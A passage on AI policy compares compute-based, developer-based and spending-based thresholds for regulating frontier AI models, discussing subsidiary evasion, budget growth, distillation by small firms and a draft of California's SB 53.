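In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler judge compute considerably more suitable as a first filter than other proposed measures. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, arguing that the distinctive risks come from the models and that developers vary widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that companies might split their research budgets among subsidiaries, but expect courts to recognize such evasion, as they do in banking law, because there are few companies at the frontier.

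They also expect a spending figure to need changing much less often than a compute figure, which may be optimistic. If a company's AI research budget grew 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of training the largest models has, it would rise from $200 million to over $1 billion in under two years. The dollar amount is also a technical parameter that someone would need the power to raise, though it should be easier to revise because legislators understand budgets better than training methods.

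The more serious objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distilling a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer for regulating models behind the frontier. They also discuss a mixed version, in which training one model above 10^26 operations, or spending a certain amount, brings the whole company under the law. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 worked partly this way, but a company that had built only small, capable models would still have had no duties under it.
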